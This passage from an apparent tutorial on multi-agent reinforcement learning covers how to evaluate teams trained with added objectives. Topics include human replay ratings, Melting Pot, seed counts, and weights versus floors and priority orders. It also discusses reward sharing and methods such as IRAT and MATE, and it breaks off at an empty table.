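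Hong and colleagues count a strong correlation with the win rate in a metric's favour. When the desired outcome goes beyond the score, that correlation is closer to a drawback, because the metric adds little to the win rate. They also tried to design scenarios that a team could win only by following the stratagem, but in the Chencang scenario RIIT found another solution. If the design had worked there, the win rate would have been enough to test whether a team followed the stratagem.

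A test game also has to be winnable. Nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and scenario produced no wins. In four of the 12 scenarios, no algorithm ever won, so those four can't yet show whether a team wins in the intended way. Hong and colleagues used default settings for the algorithms, so some of the failures may reflect poor tuning. In the scenario with the besieged base, though, an algorithm called RESZ won 78% of its games, and its replay shows the soldiers drawing the attackers back as intended.

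### Asking people to rate replays

Some outcomes are easier for people to recognise than for a program to count. In *AVA*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate StarCraft replays by two kinds of agent. One kind was trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The other, AVA, had no training on the task and used a vision-language model that received screenshots and a written description of the battle. Each rater watched five replays of each kind in random order, without being told which was which, and gave scores from 1 to 5 for avoiding exploitation of game bugs, coherent reasoning and similarity to human play.

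The table gives the average for the learned agents first, then the average for AVA.

| Raters | Avoiding bugs | Coherent reasoning | Human similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 1.3, 5.0 | 2.0, 4.3 | 1.0, 4.7 |
| Three mid-level players | 2.0, 3.7 | 2.0, 4.7 | 1.3, 4.7 |
| Two novices | 2.5, 4.0 | 2.5, 3.5 | 3.0, 4.0 |

Ma and colleagues report seven raters, but their list of participants adds up to eight, as do the groups in the table. Every average is a multiple of one third for a group of three and of one half for the pair, as expected if each rater gave one whole-number score per scale. If raters had scored each replay separately, other fractions would be likely. The study therefore probably has about eight independent judgements on each scale, even though the raters watched 80 replays between them.

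A panel of this size can detect a very large and consistent difference. If the raters had no preference, all eight would favour the same kind of agent 0.8% of the time, and all members of a panel of seven would do so 1.6% of the time. But a split of six to two or wider would happen by chance 29% of the time. So eight people are too few to choose reliably between two similar methods, and two novices are too few to establish that novices judge differently from experts. Ma and colleagues report p < 0.01 on all three scales, but their test treats the scores for the two kinds of agent as coming from separate groups of people. A test that compares each rater's two scores would fit the design better.

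The ratings also don't isolate the effect of how the agents make decisions. In the basic battle of three marines against three, the learned agents won at most 27% of games after 5 million training steps, while AVA won 75% to 81% with the commercial models. A losing team can look incoherent just because it hasn't learned the game. AVA could also look up tactics in a store of knowledge that included professional replays, which probably made its play look more human. A fairer comparison would match replays by game score, then ask people whether they see the desired outcome. To test an added outcome, the replays should come from guided and unguided teams trained with the same algorithm.

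### Unfamiliar partners and Melting Pot

Researchers can easily test agents with unfamiliar partners through *cross-play*, which combines agents from different training runs. Suppose ten unguided runs of the landmark game end with robot 1 on the left in five and on the right in the other five. Of the 90 ways to pair robot 1 from one run with robot 2 from another, only 40 cover both landmarks. If guidance puts robot 1 on the left in every run, all 90 pairs work. The added outcome then improves the game score with new partners, even though it made no difference with familiar ones. But these partners all learned alongside a guided robot 1, so the test should also include some that didn't.

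Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Developers can train their agents in a test's environment, or substrate, but never with its background population. Leibo and colleagues train the background agents with rewards for particular events and can combine the learned behaviours with simple code. In Clean Up, for example, players gather berries that stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and one background agent cleans the river only when others do. Before using a background agent, the designers run it for 10 to 30 episodes to check that it behaves as intended.

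The protocol has three modes. In *resident* mode, the agents under test outnumber the background agents, so the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few players are unfamiliar. In *visitor* mode, they are the minority and often have to fit in with the background agents' conventions. In *universalisation* mode, every player uses a copy of the same policy, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

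The last mode penalises agents that rely on a fixed division of labour. If robot 1 has learned to go left whatever happens, two copies of it both go left and score nothing. Melting Pot also draws agents independently from the trained group, so developers can't assign one agent to each role. Leibo and colleagues chose this because they wanted agents that could adapt. But when the desired outcome is a fixed role, such as robot 1 on the left, the test has to keep robot 1 in that role and change only its partners.

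The main score is the average return of the agents under test:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{agents under test}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents under test and $R_i$ is the individual return of agent $i$, so the background agents' returns don't count. Suppose one visitor joins seven background agents. A greedy visitor collects 12 berries and leaves the others with 8 each, while a restrained one collects 9 and leaves them with 10 each. The greedy visitor gets the higher score, although the group collects 68 berries with it and 79 with the restrained one.

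Leibo and colleagues therefore propose two secondary measures for the background players: their average return and how equal their returns are. The second is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. They write that it is 0 when one player receives everything, but their formula gives 1 divided by the number of players, or about 0.14 for seven. These measures are closer to what people might want from agents that share a space with them. Neither would detect a convention or a preference for the left landmark, so researchers have to add their own measures for those.

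The published scores also depend on the agents chosen for comparison. Leibo and colleagues rescale each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Often the worst agent acts at random and the best was trained directly on the test scenario. If those two earn 20 and 60 points, an agent that earns 50 gets 0.75. An agent's score can therefore change when someone adds a better agent to the comparison.

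Even a high score on held-out scenarios doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 held-out Melting Pot scenarios. They estimated several of each entry's social abilities from its results and from labels of each scenario's demands. In a simple model of this kind, the chance of success depends on ability minus demand. For example, an agent whose ability is 1 unit above the demand might succeed 73% of the time, and an agent 1 unit below it might succeed 27% of the time.

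The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not demand these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries showed stronger cooperation. The contest's organisers reported that the winner had hard-coded its policy for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams may have targeted scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. Their estimates depend on the quality of the labels, which they say need improvement. Researchers can still apply the same idea by reporting results separately for scenarios that require the desired outcome and scenarios that don't, because an overall average can hide the difference.

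Developers who see a test repeatedly can gradually fit their agents to it. The 2024 Concordia contest for language-model agents, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), guarded against this by giving entrants feedback on public scenarios during development and using held-out ones for the final evaluation. Researchers can also use a benchmark's games without following its protocol. The experiments in *CoDreamer* (2024) use four Melting Pot games but leave out the held-out scenarios, because the aim was to measure cooperation among agents trained together. The results are useful for that purpose but don't show how the agents would perform with new partners.

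### Choosing the comparison teams

To find out what the added objective did, researchers need at least three kinds of team. The first trains on the game score alone, the second adds the new reward but no other part of the method, and the third uses the full method. The difference between the first two is the effect of the reward, and the difference between the last two is the effect of everything else. A team trained on the added reward alone also helps, because it shows roughly how much of the outcome is achievable when the game score doesn't matter.

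Researchers should compute the added return for every team and also run the game-score baseline both with separate networks and with a shared one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of guiding one agent often disappeared when the unguided agents shared parameters.

Every method in a comparison should get the same amount of tuning. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings for a new method, all equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. The best of the 20 will score about 11 points above average by luck alone. If the baseline gets only one try, the new method appears better. The weight on the added reward also counts as a setting. After choosing the settings, the researcher should train every team again with new random seeds and report only those runs.

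### How many training runs

The *random seed* fixes the random numbers a training run uses, such as the starting weights of the networks. Different seeds can lead to different equilibria, so testing one trained team on thousands of games doesn't show how a team trained by the same method with another seed would do. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends 10 independent training runs for reliable confidence intervals.

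If five runs score 80, 84, 88, 92 and 96, their average is 88 and the standard 95% confidence interval is 88 ± 7.9. With ten runs and the same spread, the interval would be 88 ± 4.5. Five runs may be enough to detect a 20-point difference, but not to rule out a 5-point loss.

Averages can also be misleading. If six runs score 10 and four score 0, the mean is 6, which no team scored, and the median is 10, which hides the four failures. Ten runs are few enough to plot individually.

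Researchers comparing two methods should give an interval for the difference between them. Scores of 85 ± 4 and 92 ± 4 have overlapping intervals, but the difference is about 7 ± 5.7, which excludes zero. Researchers also need this interval to claim that achieving the desired outcome did not lower the game score, because a difference of 0 ± 8 is compatible with a loss of 8 points. They should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and check whether the interval excludes anything larger.

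### A worked results table

The numbers in this table are invented. Two robots play the landmark game many times per episode, and the best possible game score is 100. The operator wants robot 1 to use the charger at the left landmark. The added return is minus robot 1's total distance from the charger, so values closer to 0 are better. Training did not use the charging rate. "New partners" are robots that replace robot 2 in the test. Some adapt to robot 1, and others have fixed habits. Each row summarises ten training runs, with 95% intervals for the first two measures.

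| Training | Game score | Added return | Robot 1 charges | Game score, new partners | Robot 1 charges, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score, separate networks | 84 ± 3 | −41 ± 3 | 48% | 71 | 47% |
| Game score, shared network | 93 ± 2 | −40 ± 3 | 51% | 74 | 50% |
| Added reward alone | 50 ± 4 | −6 ± 1 | 96% | 66 | 95% |
| Game score and added reward, separate networks | 85 ± 4 | −14 ± 3 | 88% | 72 | 84% |
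| Full method, separate networks | 92 ± 2 | −9 ± 2 | 69% | 58 | 52% |

In the first row, robot 1 charges about half the time without any guidance, so that is the rate to beat.

The shared network in the second row adds 9 points to the game score and leaves charging almost unchanged. This network could be enough for someone who cares only about the score.

The third row shows that robot 1 can charge almost every time. The game score is only 50 because robot 2 has no incentive to learn and moves at random. The score rises to 66 with new partners because some of them can cover the other landmark.

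In the fourth row, adding the reward to the game score raises charging from 48% to 88%, and most of the improvement remains with new partners. The game score is 1 point higher than in the first row, with an interval of about ±5, so a loss of up to 4 points is still possible. This team scores 8 points less than the shared network. That gap could come from the added reward or from using separate networks. To find out, the researcher would have to train a shared network with both rewards.

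The operator should choose the team in the fourth row, even though the full method's game score is 7 points higher, with an interval of about ±4.5, and its added return is also better. Comparing only these two returns would favour the full method, but its robot 1 charges less often, at 69% instead of 88%. The robot may be waiting beside the charger without using it, which the distance reward can't detect. With new partners, the full method's game score falls to 58, and robot 1 charges hardly more often than an unguided robot.

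### Signs of a false success

A high added return can be misleading in several ways:

- The replays or a separate count don't show the outcome. This is the problem with the robot that waits beside the charger, and the designer has to repair the reward before training again.
- The outcome disappears with new partners.
- The team looks good because it does very little. In HLSMAC's Chencang scenario, the algorithm COMA kept all its units alive but never won a game, so its perfect survival rate is no sign of good strategy.
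- The team performs the right action far too often, like the algorithms that raised and lowered the barrier hundreds of times. A better measure would count the times it trapped the enemy.
- The outcome appears in only a few training runs, and the average hides the rest.
- Unguided teams improve on the outcome just as much.

Replays help with all of these checks, but a researcher who picks them by hand can find an example of almost anything. It is better to draw them at random from every training run, include games the team lost, and hide which method produced each replay until the viewer has recorded whether the outcome occurred.

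## How the added objective changes the game score

Adding an objective to training affects the game score in two ways. It can change which joint policy is best, and it can change how close training gets to the best policy. The first effect can only lower the game score or leave it unchanged, because the best policy for the game score alone already achieves the highest possible score. The second effect can raise or lower it. Suppose the highest possible game score is 10, but training on the game score alone averages 7 because some runs end badly. With an added reward, the best policy for the combined objective has a game score of only 8, but training finds it almost every time, so the average rises to 7.8.

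A rise in the score therefore shows that the unguided team was scoring below its best possible score. If a later training method gets unguided teams close to 10, the added objective will no longer raise the score, but the 2-point loss will remain.

### Three plans and a weight

To isolate the first effect, suppose training always finds the best plan and the team has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Game score | Outcome | Score + $w$ × outcome |
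|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | $10$ |
| B | 10 | 1 | $10 + w$ |
| C | 8 | 3 | $8 + 3w$ |

With $w = 0$, A and B tie, and the team may settle on either. For any weight between 0 and 1, B wins, and the designer gets one unit of the outcome without lowering the game score. At 1, B and C tie at 11. Above 1, C wins and the game score drops by 2 points.

The weight is the number of points the designer is willing to give up for one more unit of the outcome. Going from B to C gains 2 units and loses 2 points, or 1 point per unit, so the team switches when the weight passes 1. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.9 has no effect, raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the game score by 2 points, and raising it from 1.1 to 50 has no further effect. The threshold also depends on the units. If the designer measures the outcome in centimetres instead of metres, the same switch happens at a weight of 0.01.

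A weighted sum can also exclude a plan the designer would like. Suppose a fourth plan, D, has a score of 9 and an outcome of 1.8. D beats B only if $w$ is above 1.25 and beats C only if $w$ is below 0.83, so no weight selects it.

### Floors and priority orders

The designer can set a *floor*, a minimum score, instead of a weight, and ask for as much of the outcome as possible while meeting it. A floor of 10 gives B, a floor of 9 gives D, and a floor of 8 gives C. A floor is often easier to choose than a weight, because people who run a warehouse are more likely to know how many deliveries they need than how many a full battery is worth.

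Training usually enforces a floor by adjusting a weight so that the score counts for more while the team is below the floor. This controls the average score rather than the score in each game. A team that uses B in half its games and C in the other half averages a score of 9 and an outcome of 2. This is better than D on average, but half of the team's games score only 8.

A third option is a strict priority order, also called a *lexicographic* order. The team first maximises one objective and uses the next one only to break ties. The team picks B if the score comes first and C if the outcome comes first.

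If the score comes first, the added outcome affects the choice only when estimated scores tie exactly. If the estimated score is 10.02 for A and 10.00 for B, the rule picks A and the outcome is 0. Route planners can use strict orders more easily because their costs are often whole numbers of steps, which makes exact ties more likely. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025), for instance, plans paths for a group of agents by minimising the team's most important total cost before it considers the next one. For learned policies, *LPPG-RL* (2025) enforces the order through constraints and accepts a policy that is optimal within a margin $\epsilon$. A margin of 0.1 would allow B. A margin of 2.5 would also allow C, so the order would work like a floor 2.5 points below the best score.

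Rosen (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains*, uses a *team morality chain*, which lists norms in order of priority and puts the task reward after all of them. In Rosen's example, a team of rescue robots has to put out fires and evacuate casualties while following norms such as never harming a human and minimising collateral damage. Rosen objects to penalties and thresholds because they don't directly express an order in which no amount of task reward can make up for breaking a norm.

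A large enough weight can produce the same choice as a strict order. Among plans A, B and C, outcomes differ by at least 1 and scores by at most 2, so any weight above 2 guarantees that the outcome comes first. Rosen is working on bounds of this kind for deterministic policies. But if two policies differ in outcome by only 0.01, the weight has to exceed 200, and the task reward becomes such a small part of the total that the agents may hardly learn the task. On a single-agent benchmark published by Rosen and others, standard methods struggled with strict hierarchies even when the task was simple. The team version is in progress and has no results yet.

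Putting the outcome first also sets no limit on how much game score can be lost to improve it. A plan with a score of 0 and an outcome of 3.1 would beat C. That is right for a rule like "never harm a human", but not for a preference about which robot takes the left landmark.

### One price for the team, different weights for its members

If a team has agreed on a weight, it doesn't follow that every agent should train on that weight. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart. The user sets a *team preference*, a pair of weights that add up to 1, and each agent learns its own *individual preference* over the same objectives. Equal team weights of 0.5 correspond to $w = 1$ in the example above. Training repeats these steps:

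1. A central critic estimates, separately for each objective, how much better an agent's action was than its average action, with the other agents' actions fixed.
2. Each agent combines these estimates using its individual preference and updates its policy.
3. The team plays again, and the program judges the new play by the team preference.
4. The program adjusts each individual preference in the direction that would have made the update better for the team.

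For example, an agent that has already reached its landmark has little left to gain on the task, so it may help the team most by saving energy. One version of the method learns a fixed preference for each agent, and another lets the preference change from step to step.

Xia and Herrmann tested both in four particle-navigation tasks, with the task reward as the first objective and low energy use as the second. They trained one policy for each of several evenly spaced team preferences, then dropped every *dominated* policy, meaning one for which another policy did at least as well on both objectives and better on at least one. In the three-plan example, this removes A because B has the same score and a better outcome.

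They compared the remaining policies by *hypervolume*, the area the policies cover when plotted on a graph of the two objectives. Measured from zero, C covers an area of 8 × 3 and B adds 2 × 1, for a total of 26.

| Task | Best PPO baseline | Separate credit for each objective | With changing individual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,512 ± 19 | 1,570 ± 9 | 1,595 ± 20 |
| Formation | 1,975 ± 40 | 2,179 ± 23 | 2,196 ± 16 |
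| Line | 1,697 ± 14 | 1,959 ± 26 | 1,966 ± 24 |
| Reference | 2,413 ± 37 | 2,567 ± 22 | 2,587 ± 28 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the agents separate credit for each objective. Individual preferences added between 0.4% and 1.6%, and the ranges overlap in all four tasks. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does give some theoretical support for agents differing, by deriving conditions under which diverse preferences improve the team. Hypervolume summarises a whole set of policies, so it doesn't show how much task reward is lost for a given saving in energy.

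### How an extra signal can help a team score

The second effect, on how well training works, has several causes. One is that an extra signal can break a tie. In the landmark game, a small bonus that makes robot 1 favour the left landmark gives robot 2 a reason to go right. The guided teams in the sections on Simple Spread and Hanabi probably gained partly this way.

An extra signal can also make up for rewards that are too rare to learn from. Suppose three agents earn a reward only when all of them are at a landmark at once. If each is at one 5% of the time by chance, independently of the others, they earn the reward on one step in 8,000. If an added reward based on distance gets each agent there half the time, they earn it on one step in 8, which is often enough to learn from.

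The third cause is predictability. If robot 2 can tell where robot 1 is heading, it can choose a different landmark without any instructions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, made predictability itself the extra reward. Each agent learns a model $f$ that predicts its next observation from its current observation $o$ and action $a$. Its intrinsic reward is:

$$r_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}}\lVert o'_j - f(o_j, a)\rVert$$

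Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of nearby agents (including the agent itself), $o_j$ is the part of the agent's observation that neighbour $j$ can also see, and $o'_j$ is the same part one step later. The reward is highest when the agent does what its neighbours would predict. The agent can't access its neighbours' models, so it uses its own instead. In competitive games, one version reverses the sign for opponents, so the agent earns more reward when its actions are harder for them to predict.

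The table compares the best version of ELIGN in each task with a team that received only the sparse game reward. The ranges are standard errors over five training runs. The last column divides the difference by its standard error. With five runs per method, the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2.3.

| Task | Game reward only | Best ELIGN version | Do the ranges overlap? | Difference in standard errors |
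|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 3 agents | 139.1 ± 13.6 | 155.9 ± 5.1 | Yes | 1.2 |
| Navigation with unlike agents, 4 agents | 284.4 ± 12.8 | 311.7 ± 10.9 | No | 1.6 |
| Physical deception | 93.6 ± 8.6 | 101.7 ± 6.3 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Predator-prey | −4.7 ± 2.4 | −2.5 ± 1.7 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Keep-away | 4.6 ± 3.3 | 19.5 ± 5.1 | No | 2.5 |
| Football exercise | 0.020 ± 0.001 | 0.025 ± 0.001 | No | 3.5 |

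Only keep-away and football pass the threshold, and in both the best-scoring version was the one that rewards agents for surprising their opponents. Neither purely cooperative task passes, so the evidence that predictability raises a team's score is weak. Picking the best version after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is. Other versions lowered the average score. In physical deception, where agents have to hide which landmark is the goal, rewarding them for matching their own predictions cut the score from 93.6 to 69.9.

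Two further tests give some support to the explanation. ELIGN teams covered more goals than the others when the agents started at equal distances from all the goals, so that their positions didn't suggest which agent should go where. When Ma and colleagues added noise to the prediction model, the teams tended to score lower, although the model's error accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

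A warehouse worker might want robots to be predictable for the sake of predictability itself. But Ma and colleagues point out that predictable behaviour isn't necessarily easy for people to interpret. A robot may turn as another robot's model predicts and still puzzle the worker.

### Mixing each agent's preferences with the team reward

The agents themselves may have preferences about how to do the task, like musicians in a band who each have their own taste. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent $k$ on a mixture of the team reward and a reward for its own preferred way of acting:

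$$R_k^{\text{mix}} = \alpha_k R_{\text{team}} + (1-\alpha_k) R_k$$

With $\alpha_k = 1$, the agent cares only about the team, and with $\alpha_k = 0$, only about its own preference.

They first worked out how selfish the agents can be before the best team result stops being an equilibrium. Let $\delta_k$ be what agent $k$ gains in its own reward by switching to another action, and let $\delta_e$ be the change in the team reward, which is zero or negative. If $\delta_k$ is positive, switching doesn't pay as long as:

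$$\alpha_k > \frac{\delta_k}{\delta_k - \delta_e}$$

Suppose robot 1 is at the left landmark and robot 2 is at the right one, but robot 2 would get 1 point of personal value from being at the left one. If it moved there, it would gain 1 point and the team would lose 10, so $\alpha$ only has to exceed 1/11, or about 0.09. If robot 2 valued the left landmark at 30 points, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 0.75. The condition guarantees that the good result is an equilibrium, but training may still not reach it.

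In the first experiment, four predators had to surround one prey on a 10×10 grid. They earned 1 point for a capture and lost 1 if they hadn't made one after 100 steps. The program inferred each predator's own reward from examples of its preferred behaviour, and the predator first learned to imitate those examples. In the second experiment, four agents each played a note, and the team earned points for valid chords. Only 48 of the 20,736 combinations of four notes are valid, so agents playing at random rarely find one.

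In both the predator-prey and chord tasks, agents trained on some mixture of the team reward and their own preferences beat agents trained on the team reward alone. In a search over 34 training runs, the four predators did best with $\alpha$ values of 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, which means they all gave more weight to their own preferences than to the team reward. They caught the prey in 17.7 steps on average, which Durugkar and colleagues report was more than twice as good as the strongest baseline. For chords, the best values after 29 runs were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and the result was more than three times as good as with the team reward alone.

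The predators' preferences were unusually helpful. Three of the four available types were hunting strategies from earlier research that already catch the prey, so a predator that follows its preference is mostly getting expert advice. More surprisingly, mixing preferences with the team reward also did better than the team reward alone when all the predators preferred random actions, although these predators did worse overall. The size of the gains is uncertain because the best result from 34 runs is probably partly luck. The experiments measured only the team's task, so they don't show how well each agent satisfied its own preference.

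### Sharing rewards between agents

So far, the extra reward has come from outside the game. When agents have different rewards to begin with, a designer can also redistribute those. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, studied whether this is enough to steer a group towards a new goal. They work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A *reward-sharing matrix* $A$ sets how much of each agent's loss goes to every other agent, where $A_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s loss that agent $j$ takes on. In one of their examples with three agents, agent 1 minimises:

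$$\ell_1^A = 0.9\,\ell_1 + 0.3\,\ell_2 + 0.5\,\ell_3$$

If the original losses are 10, 20 and 30, agent 1's new loss is 9 + 6 + 15 = 30, so it now has good reason to help agent 3. The agents learn the matrix during training with D3C, a method designed to reduce the group's total loss. Kwon and colleagues replaced that total with other goals. An optional penalty keeps the matrix close to one that leaves each agent with its original, selfish reward.

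Under *budget balance*, the shares of each agent's loss must add up to 1, so loss can move between agents but can't disappear. Without this rule, some loss can disappear, which economists call *money burning*.

#### Which targets two prisoners can reach

The first test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players 1 and 2 choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ell_1 = x_1^2 + (x_2-1)^2, \qquad \ell_2 = x_2^2 + (x_1-1)^2$$

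Each player does best by choosing 0, whatever the other does. When both choose 0, each loses 1, but if both chose 0.5, each would lose only 0.5.

With sharing, player 1 minimises $A_{11}\ell_1 + A_{21}\ell_2$. Setting the slope with respect to $x_1$ to zero, and doing the same for player 2, gives the equilibrium:

$$x_1 = \frac{A_{21}}{A_{11}+A_{21}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{A_{12}}{A_{12}+A_{22}}$$

The designer can therefore pick a target and look for a matrix that produces it.

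| Target $(x_1, x_2)$ | Shares of player 1's loss | Shares of player 2's loss | Original losses at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 to self, 0 to player 2 | 0 to player 1, 1 to self | 1, 1 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.58, 0.58 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.08, 1.28 |

The last row breaks budget balance, because 20% of player 1's loss and 80% of player 2's vanish. No balanced matrix reaches that target, which requires $A_{21} = A_{11}/4$ and $A_{12} = 4A_{22}$. If each player's shares add up to 1, the first condition becomes $1 - A_{22} = 0.25 - A_{22}$, which is impossible. In general, balanced sharing can reach a target only if both numbers are at most 0.5 or both are at least 0.5. Sharing with money burning can reach any target.

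In simulations, D3C reached the targets that the theory allows and got close to many of the others, with larger errors for targets farther from the reachable area. The penalty for changing the original rewards pulled both players back towards 0, which usually made the result worse for both the old and new goals.

#### Drivers, a shortcut and some trees

The second test is a road network where four drivers travel from S to E. The roads from S to A and from B to E take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on them, while the roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. Two drivers take each route, and each trip lasts 65 minutes. If the city opens an instant shortcut from A to B, every driver gains by using it, whatever the others do. All four then drive S–A–B–E, and each trip lasts 80 minutes.

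Kwon and colleagues trained the drivers towards four goals: low total travel time, equal travel times, both of these together, and low carbon emissions. For emissions, they imagined one tree on each of the original routes and two on the route with the shortcut, with each tree offsetting the emissions of one car. The network is small enough to work out by hand how much travel time cleaner traffic adds.

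| Drivers via A only, via B only, via the shortcut | Average time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4 (each driver for themselves) | 80 minutes | 2 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 65 minutes | 2 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 66.25 minutes | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 67.5 minutes | 0 |

Removing all emissions adds 2.5 minutes per driver compared with the fastest arrangement, but saves 12.5 minutes compared with what selfish drivers do. Whether the added goal makes travel slower depends on which of these the designer uses as the baseline.

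Over ten training runs per goal, drivers generally did best on the goal they trained for. The exception was travel time, which was shorter for drivers who trained for short and equal times than for drivers who trained for short times alone. The added goal can't have improved the best possible time, so it must have made a good arrangement easier to learn.

#### Clean Up with unfamiliar partners

The third test used Clean Up, a Melting Pot game in which apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Seven agents earn rewards for eating apples but not for cleaning. When all of them train on the group's total reward, the group does well, but the result is unfair because two or three agents clean all the time while the others eat.

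Kwon and colleagues used D3C to train agents for a high total reward, equal rewards, or both. Training for both gave about the same total as training every agent on the group's reward, and divided the apples much more evenly. Training for equality alone also produced equal rewards, but only because no agent ate many apples. Training each agent on its own reward had the same result, as did, more surprisingly, using D3C with the total as the only goal. A measure of equality should be reported with the total, because a group can score well on equality when every agent gets very little.

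The agents then played with unfamiliar bots in held-out Melting Pot scenarios. Kwon and colleagues mention six scenarios in the text but list seven in a table. The bots included free riders, players who took turns cleaning and players who cleaned only if others did. The score was still the number of apples the trained agents ate. The agents trained for both a high total and equality had the highest average score. They scored higher than agents trained directly on the test scenarios, whose results were meant to show roughly the highest achievable score.

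These agents probably scored better with new partners because they had learned to take turns. An agent that has only ever cleaned may be of little use in a group that already has enough cleaners, and one that has only ever eaten depends on others to clean. An agent that can do both can fit into either kind of group. Kwon and colleagues give roughly this explanation but didn't test it. The result shows that an added goal can improve the original score with new partners, but three training runs in one game aren't enough to show that it usually does.

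#### Nothing to share in a true team

When all agents already have the same reward, sharing doesn't change which joint policies are best or where the equilibria are. If every agent's loss is $g$, the agent in the example above minimises $0.9g + 0.3g + 0.5g = 1.7g$, which only scales its loss. The same holds for any matrix that leaves each agent with some positive share, with or without budget balance.

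The two solutions of the landmark game stay tied however much reward the agents share, so the designer has to add a new reward to favour one of them. Reward sharing suits groups whose members start with different goals, such as drivers or companies.

### Methods that protect the original objective

An extra reward meant only as a training aid should help the team learn without changing its final behavior. Potential-based shaping allows this for rewards of one particular form. Two newer methods accept any reward and keep it out of the final objective by training separate policies.

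*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from frequent hand-written rewards, and the team policy learns from the rare team reward. Only the individual policy acts during training, and both policies learn from the games it plays. Early on, a penalty pulls the team policy towards the individual policy, so that the team policy picks up basic skills. Later this penalty fades, and another pulls the individual policy towards the team policy, so that the games it plays become more useful to the team. After training, only the team policy acts.

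Wang and colleagues tested the method, IRAT, with individual rewards of different quality:

- Helpful rewards: five predators chase two prey. Each predator earns points for approaching and hitting a prey, but the team scores only when at least two predators hit the same one.
- Misleading rewards: four agents have to discover two landmarks, and each agent's penalty is its distance to the nearest undiscovered one. An agent standing at a landmark has a penalty of 0. Once the team discovers that landmark, the penalty might jump to 1.5, so the agents learn to stay where they are and stop exploring.
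- Conflicting rewards: three agents have to reach a small landmark at the same time, which they can't do without touching. Their individual rewards penalise collisions.

IRAT had the highest team reward in all three tasks. In the second, the comparison methods found at most one landmark. In the third, adding the two rewards together gave the agents a reason to avoid what the team was supposed to do.

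The football results are the most informative about the game score because teams could also learn from the team reward alone. Wang and colleagues added individual rewards for good passes, shots, positions and possession, and trained each method for 50 million steps with four seeds. IRAT averaged 6 goals per match within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million, but teams trained only on goals had caught up with IRAT by the end. Teams trained on the sum of both rewards improved quickly at first but finished below the teams trained only on goals, so whether the sum appeared to raise or lower the score depended on how long training ran.

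In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) use a separate policy for each extra reward and another for the true reward. At every step, a controller picks which policy acts. The controller trains only on the true reward, so it can learn to ignore a policy that doesn't help. All the policies learn from each other's experience.

Yang and colleagues tested their method, MATE, in a StarCraft battle between two groups of three marines. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the extra reward was the damage dealt to the enemy. Agents trained only on damage didn't learn to protect themselves, and their teams won about half their games. Adding the win reward to the damage reward didn't help. Teams trained only on wins hardly learned at all, because wins were too rare. Teams trained with MATE or IRAT won nearly every game. Yang and colleagues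 also show that MATE still converges to the best policy for the true reward when it uses a simple form of Q-learning, but one small battle is a narrow test of how well it works in practice.

Both methods protect the game score by keeping the added reward out of the final objective. In the three-plan example, that objective doesn't favor B over A, and the final policy will never choose C. The methods are therefore a poor fit for an outcome that people want for its own sake. A designer who wants such an outcome has to keep it in the final objective, using a weight, a floor or a priority order, and accept that the game score may fall. That loss may be worth accepting, as with the helper agents in Honor of Kings, which won slightly less often but were much more popular with players.

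### Choosing the weight

Nobody can work out the thresholds in advance for a large game, so the designer has to find them by training teams with different weights:

1. Train one team on the game score alone and another on the added reward alone. Their results show the range of each return and therefore which weights are worth trying.
2. Choose weights that grow by a constant factor, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, because the thresholds could be anywhere on the scale.
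3. Train several teams per weight, all with the same number of steps, and record the game score, the added return and a separate measure of the outcome.
4. Plot the score against the outcome, with one point per team, and drop the weights that another weight beats on both.
5. For each remaining step up in weight, divide the points lost by the outcome gained.
6. Pick a weight, train new teams with it, and report their results together with the price.

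This example continues the case of the two robots and the charger, where the best possible game score is 100. The numbers are invented.

| Weight | Game score | Robot 1 charges | Price of the last step, in points per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
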